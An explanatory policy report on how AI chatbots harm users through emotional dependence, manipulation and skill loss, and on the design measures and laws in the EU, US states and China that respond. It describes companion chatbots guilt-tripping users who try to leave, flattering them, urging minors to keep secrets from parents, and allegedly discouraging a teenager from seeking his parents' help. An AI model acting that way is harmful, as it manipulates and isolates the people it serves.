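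Companies' safety frameworks, which link test results to release decisions, were first designed to address other dangers. Ibrahim and colleagues describe the 2023 frameworks from OpenAI and Anthropic as ways to manage misuse and catastrophic risks. Google DeepMind added a threshold for harmful manipulation to its framework in September 2025, and a model that reaches it needs a further safety review before general release. But the threshold covers severe, large-scale harm, so an AI companion that pleads with users to stay would probably fall well below it.

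Companies that use AI rarely mention these harms either. Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026), in *Unmitigated?*, examined public documents from the world's 100 largest listed companies and a random sample of the next 900. They counted any statement that recognised a risk as relevant, whether or not the company described a response. The table shows the results for the two categories closest to harms to users, with discrimination for comparison:

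| | 100 largest companies | 1,000 largest companies (estimate) |
|---|---|---|
| Acknowledged no AI risk | 32% | 62% |
| Acknowledged discrimination | 41% | 18.5% |
| Acknowledged over-reliance and unsafe use | 6% | 1.5% |
| Acknowledged loss of human agency | 4% | 0.4% |

Some of this silence is reasonable, because a mining company has less reason to discuss emotional dependence than a company that runs a chatbot. But even among the 18 largest companies in the information sector, which includes software, media and telecommunications, only five acknowledged over-reliance and four acknowledged loss of agency.

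The study doesn't cover OpenAI or Anthropic, because neither was listed when the researchers drew their sample in December 2025. Most of the documents date from early 2026 or before, and some companies may have said more since. The documents also may not reflect what companies do, since a company can manage a risk without mentioning it or mention one without acting on it. Saeri and colleagues found that 71 of the 100 largest companies reported some measure to reduce AI risks, but companies rarely explained which risk a measure was for. Outsiders therefore usually can't tell whether a general promise of "human oversight" includes checking that employees can still do the work without AI.

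## What can design and law do about these harms?

Designers and lawmakers can reduce many harms to users, but the measures with the best evidence are rarely the ones that laws require. Experiments support tutoring tools that withhold the answer and chatbots that flatter users less. Several new laws instead require break reminders, whose effects are largely unknown. Most of these laws deal with companion chatbots, children and suicide, and hardly any address skill loss.

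### Matching the measure to the harm

To be useful, a measure has to interrupt a step that leads to the harm. For example, a homework assistant that asks for an attempt first makes it harder for a pupil to copy. A notice that the assistant is an AI doesn't have this effect, because the pupil already knows.

| Measure | Step it interrupts | What researchers have measured |
|---|---|---|
| Tutoring mode that withholds solutions | The pupil copies instead of practising | A guided chatbot partly reduced the harm to pupils' later maths |
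| Questions before an answer | The user accepts an answer without thinking | Examples, but no effect on skills |
| Feedback that challenges the user | The chatbot confirms a one-sided story | People saw themselves as less in the right and were readier to make up |
| A plain goodbye | Guilt or curiosity keeps the user talking | People left after 16 seconds on average, against 42 to 98 after manipulative replies |
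| Less human-like wording | The user comes to feel that somebody is there | Wording affects trust, but its effect on later dependence is unclear |
| Break reminders | A long session continues unnoticed | Largely untested |
| Regular work without AI | Experts stop using a skill | Benefits in simulations, not in workplaces |

Chalkidis and Søgaard propose "critical AI feedback", in which an assistant questions the user before or instead of giving a long answer. They tried it on DeepSeek V3.2 by adding a standing instruction to balance the user's requests against the user's cognitive abilities. When someone wanted a recipe, the model asked questions that might send them to check the fridge. Developers could also reward this behaviour during training. But the researchers tried only three toy examples and say the effects still need testing, so it is unclear whether such questions make users think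 or only delay the answer.

Challenging feedback has better support, from the experiments on sycophancy and personal conflicts. *AI Chatbots* (2026), from Virginia's Joint Commission on Technology and Science, describes another experiment, with 3,000 people. Those who received uncritical affirmation from an AI found that later conversations with humans took more effort, and were less satisfied with their offline social lives. A less flattering chatbot might therefore help even people who never ask it for advice about a quarrel.

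Making a chatbot less human-like is harder than adding a label, because designers would have to change its wording. According to the Centre for Future Generations' *How the effects of AI systems compound in people and society*, first-person pronouns and phrases such as "I am here for you" can increase trust, and speech has a stronger effect than text. A label can correct the belief that a chatbot is a person, but few regular users of a companion app hold that belief. Changing the wording overnight could cause existing users the kind of grief that followed Replika's update, so it would be safer to start with new accounts.

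Break reminders miss a common pattern of use. A student who talks to a companion for an hour every evening would never see a reminder set to appear after two or three hours of continuous use. Chalkidis and Søgaard also doubt that people with a compulsive habit will follow a suggestion to take a break. They compare these reminders to the warnings on tobacco and alcohol, and favour enforced time limits for the most vulnerable users. Companies could easily build these limits, since they already cut off free users who reach a usage limit. But a hard limit could cut off someone in crisis, so it would need an exception for such cases.

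At work, the equivalent of a tutoring mode is regular practice without AI, as aviation regulators require of pilots. If AI caused the fall in detection in the Polish colonoscopy study, working without AI on some days was not enough to prevent it. Hospitals that run practice sessions without AI should therefore record how well their doctors perform in them, to check whether the practice is working.

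### The EU's ban on manipulation

Article 5(1)(a) of the EU's AI Act bans some manipulative AI outright. The German regulator's summary, the Bundesnetzagentur's *Prohibited practices*, lists four conditions, all of which must hold:

1. Someone places an AI system on the market, puts it into service or uses it.
2. The system deploys subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques.
3. It does so "with the objective or the effect" of materially distorting people's behaviour.
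4. It causes significant harm or is reasonably likely to.

A companion app's plea of "Please don't leave, I need you!" could meet the second condition, since the app has no such need. The fourth condition is much harder to meet. A single plea, which kept people for less than half a minute in the experiment on farewells, does no significant harm. A year of such pleas might help to isolate someone, and a regulator could act before that harm occurred if it had evidence that the harm was likely.

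The Future of Privacy Forum's *Red Lines under the EU AI Act* explains that lawmakers widened the originally proposed ban to cover systems that distort behaviour without anyone intending it. Chalkidis and Søgaard are therefore too quick to argue that addiction escapes the ban because companies don't intend it. However, the condition about techniques still includes the word "purposefully". A company could argue that a plea which emerged from training on user feedback wasn't purposeful, and a regulator could answer that it was still deceptive.

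Under Recital 29, part of the Act's explanatory introduction, significant harms include important effects on physical or psychological health or financial interests, so severe emotional dependence could qualify. Skill loss isn't listed, though the words "in particular" leave the list open. The larger obstacle to covering skill loss is that most deskilling involves no manipulation, as when an assistant writes an essay because a student asked for one.

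The ban has applied since 2 February 2025, and authorities have been able to enforce it since 2 August 2025. In early 2026 the Future of Privacy Forum reported that no authority had announced any action under the Act's list of prohibited practices.

Article 14 of the Act is more relevant to skill. It requires providers to design high-risk systems, such as some of those used in medicine or recruitment, so that the people overseeing them can stay aware of automation bias. Employers must also assign this oversight to people with the necessary competence and training. In July 2026, the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed the duties for high-risk systems to December 2027 and August 2028. These duties will protect the quality of oversight, but they will not entitle workers to practice time if their other skills fade.

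The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025 as a voluntary way for developers to show that they comply with the Act, treats manipulation as a danger to society. Under the code, developers of the most advanced models must assess harmful manipulation as one of four systemic risks, alongside weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks and loss of control. The code describes this manipulation as strategically distorting the beliefs or behaviour of large populations or powerful decision-makers. That would cover a model that could swing an election, but probably not a companion that makes one user feel guilty.

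### Companion chatbot laws in the United States

California's SB 243, in force since 1 January 2026, was the first comprehensive state law on companion chatbots. It covers systems that can meet a user's social needs and sustain a relationship over many conversations. Gluck (2026), in *Comparison of Chatbot Laws*, sets it beside newer laws in Oregon and Washington, which take effect on 1 January 2027. All three require companies to detect signs of suicidal thinking and refer users to crisis services. They differ much more on emotional dependence:

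| | California SB 243 | Oregon SB 1546 | Washington HB 2225 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Notice to adults that the chatbot is not human | If a reasonable person would be misled | If a reasonable person would think it human | At the start and every three hours |
| Reminders for minors | Break reminder every three hours | Break reminder every three hours | Notice every hour, but no break reminder |
| Guilt-tripping minors who try to leave | No rule | Companies must take reasonable measures to prevent it | Companies must take reasonable measures to prevent it |
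| Encouraging minors to rely only on the chatbot | No rule | No specific rule | Companies must take reasonable measures to prevent it |

Washington's list for minors is the most detailed. It also covers excessive praise meant to create attachment, advice to keep secrets from parents, and requests to buy things to keep the relationship going. Researchers have observed these tactics in companion apps. Adults get no equivalent protection in any of the three states.

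The definitions in these laws may leave out much of the problem. Oregon's law applies only to systems that remember earlier conversations, ask unprompted emotional questions and sustain a personal dialogue. California exempts bots used only for purposes such as customer service or productivity. JCOTS warns that long lists of exemptions could leave mainstream chatbots uncovered. It cites a UK survey of teenagers in which 79% had used an AI companion and ChatGPT was the preferred one. The same exemptions keep these laws from addressing skill loss. Oregon excludes educational and productivity software, and Washington excludes narrow teaching tools that offer no open-ended companionship.

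One reason to treat dedicated companion apps differently, at least in a crisis, comes from a test JCOTS describes of 25 chatbots in simulated adolescent emergencies. General-purpose chatbots responded appropriately more than 80% of the time, while companion apps did so only 22.2% of the time.

Other states have followed. *Chatbot laws* (Eichen and Leong, 2026) counted 11 states with chatbot laws in June 2026, and JCOTS counted 16 by the end of July. *2026 State Chatbot Laws* (Orrick, 2026) reports that Idaho and Nebraska have passed conversational AI safety acts that take effect in July 2027. Tennessee bans AI systems from presenting themselves as licensed mental health professionals, and WashU Law lists that law as effective from July 2026. Congress had not passed a chatbot law by August, but the House had approved a bill that would require break reminders for minors.

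Bengio and colleagues warn that governments may entrench ineffective measures if they act too early, and leave people exposed to harm if they wait for conclusive evidence. The three-hour reminder seems to be a case of acting too early, since states have copied it from one another before anyone has established that it works. JCOTS still recommends legislation, partly because voluntary promises by social media companies achieved so little. It also recommends that the legislature review the results after a year, which would give Virginia a chance to drop measures that fail.

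### China's rules on human-like AI

China's Interim Measures on human-like AI services, in force since 15 July 2026, address emotional dependence most directly. They apply to services that imitate a person's character and way of communicating in order to provide continuing emotional interaction. According to Latham & Watkins' *China Introduces Rules for AI Companion and Emotional Interaction Services* (2026), providers must not:

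- aim to replace real social interaction or induce addiction
- use emotional manipulation to induce unreasonable decisions that harm users' interests
- obstruct a user who wants to leave
- offer virtual partners or relatives to anyone under 18.

Adults receive a reminder after every two consecutive hours of use, and a different one if they show signs of excessive dependence. A provider that detects a threat to someone's life must intervene and notify that person's guardian or emergency contact.

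In City-Yuwa's *人工知能擬人化インタラクティブサービス管理暫定弁法* (2026), a full Japanese translation, Article 8 bans services that pander to users excessively, induce dependence or addiction, and damage users' real relationships. Read literally, the ban applies only if a service does all three. Article 20 requires providers to give advance notice before ending a service, which would help users prepare for losing a companion. It doesn't clearly cover an update that changes the companion's personality while the service keeps running.

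The rules expressly exclude work assistants and educational services that involve no continuing emotional interaction, so they don't address most skill loss either. They also do more than protect users. *Top cyberspace regulator to regulate AI services that offer emotional interaction* (Jiang, 2026) reports that the regulator's stated aims include national security. Providers must also suppress content that conflicts with "socialist core values". Another government could adopt the rules on dependence without the national security aims or the content restrictions.

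### An adult who says her companion helps

Suppose a 45-year-old woman who works nights pays for an AI companion and talks to it for two and a half hours after most shifts. She knows it is software, says it helps her sleep and doesn't want to stop. She could keep the companion under the rules in China, Washington and California. In China she would see a reminder after two hours. Under Washington's law she would see a notice at the start, and under California's she would probably see nothing, because she isn't misled.

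She could still object that how she spends her mornings is her own business. This is a strong objection to compulsory time limits, and to any rule that makes a company judge whether she is too dependent. To judge that, the company would have to monitor intimate conversations for a condition that experts struggle to define. In the United States she might also have a constitutional argument. JCOTS notes that the First Amendment protects a right to listen as well as to speak, though it is too early to know whether courts will apply this to chatbots.

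The objection is much weaker against a ban on guilt-tripping. The user chose a companion, and a rule that stops the company from making it act distressed when she says goodbye leaves that choice intact. She could still ask for a character who begs her to stay if she enjoys that.

If an adult chooses to use a companion chatbot, asking for her informed consent is a better response than citing concern for her welfare, because it takes her choice seriously. But she can consent only to what she understands, and JCOTS cites research in which companion chatbots routinely contradicted their own privacy policies. Her consent may also become outdated as her use changes. In a six-month study that JCOTS describes, people who began by using a chatbot for tasks often drifted into intimacy with it. JCOTS suggests making restrained behaviour the default and letting adults switch on romance or simulated empathy.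 She could still choose these features with a few clicks, but her account would then record a preference she might want to keep private.

Concern for children justifies stricter rules for them, but not for her. The GUARD Act, a bill before Congress, may affect her anyway, because it would enforce a ban on companions for minors by requiring every user to verify their age. An age limit is also a rough guide to who needs protection. Oregon will require companies to try to stop their companions from simulating loneliness when a 17-year-old says goodbye, but not when an 18-year-old does. The Centre for Future Generations describes vulnerability as a gradient that includes everyone, since isolation or a crisis can put someone at risk who wasn't before.

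She might also change her mind. If she wishes at 50 that she had spent those hours with friends, her regret would be evidence that the companion had harmed her, though not proof. People also regret good decisions, and she might equally have regretted five lonely years without it. A regulator can't use a regret she doesn't yet have to overrule her now. But the possibility that she will regret it is a good reason to give her tools for limiting her own use, such as the usage summaries that JCOTS proposes or a daily limit that she sets and the app enforces. Such a limit is hard to call paternalistic because she chose it in advance.

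### When people use the safer product less

A company that adopts these measures may lose business. In the experiment on farewells, a reply that teased "one more thing" held people for 82 seconds longer than a neutral goodbye. For an app whose users say goodbye a million times a day, the same effect would add:

82 × 1,000,000 / 3,600 ≈ 22,800 hours of use a day

An app that shows adverts earns more the longer people use it, so a rival that lets them leave sooner gives up revenue. The incentive is less simple for a flat subscription, because every extra message uses computing power that the company has to pay for. But a subscriber who rarely opens the app may cancel, so the company still has a reason to keep people coming back.

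Employers face a similar conflict over skills. A firm that sets aside an afternoon a week for programming without AI loses output immediately, while much of the benefit may go to the programmer's next employer.

Companies do sometimes accept the loss. In 2025, while facing lawsuits over the deaths of young users, Character.AI stopped offering open-ended chats to minors. A law can make such decisions easier by binding competitors too, if the penalties are large enough to matter. China caps fines at 200,000 yuan (about $30,000), though authorities can also order a company to stop providing the service. California and Oregon let users claim at least $1,000 per violation, so 100,000 successful claims would cost a company at least $100 million. But each user would have to show that the violation injured them.

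### Proving that a chatbot caused the harm

In a civil case, a claimant usually has to show that the defendant's conduct more likely than not caused the harm. Suppose that 10 in every 100,000 people would have a mental health crisis in a given year without a chatbot, and 15 would with one. The chatbot then accounts for five of the 15 crises, and the chance that it caused any particular one is:

(15 − 10) / 15 = 33%

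On these statistics alone, all 15 people would lose their claims, even though the chatbot had harmed five of them. A claimant could win on statistics alone only if the chatbot more than doubled the risk.

Chat logs can strengthen an individual's claim because they preserve what the chatbot wrote, giving the claimant more evidence than a conversation with a person would. The Centre for Future Generations describes lawsuits against OpenAI in which the logs allegedly show ChatGPT discouraging a teenager from turning to his parents. A company can still reply that the user was already ill or would have found the same encouragement elsewhere. If the harm built up over months, there may also be no single message that caused it.

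The Centre for Future Generations argues that social media companies have exploited this difficulty by telling courts that the research is inconclusive while withholding the data that could settle it. It wants governments to require access for independent researchers before the same thing happens with AI. Access would help, but a chatbot company's data may be less decisive than the Centre suggests, because the records cover conversations and contain little about whether a user was seeing friends or sleeping.

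Courts have held companies liable even though researchers still disagree about social media's average effect on mental health. JCOTS reports a $375 million verdict against Meta in New Mexico for misleading the public about safety, and a California case that found Meta and YouTube liable for addictive design. A case about what a company said or did can avoid much of this scientific dispute. Pennsylvania, for example, is suing the company behind Character.AI over a chatbot called "Emilie" that presented itself as a doctor of psychiatry. That case depends mainly on how the chatbot described itself, which is far easier to prove than why a patient got worse.

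Someone who has lost a skill would have the weakest case. A programmer, for example, would need a record of what they could do before they started using AI, and evidence that they would otherwise have kept practising. The company could point out that the programmer had asked for all the code. JCOTS recommends mandatory incident reports to collect better evidence, but these would probably not help, because a skill fades without any single incident to report.
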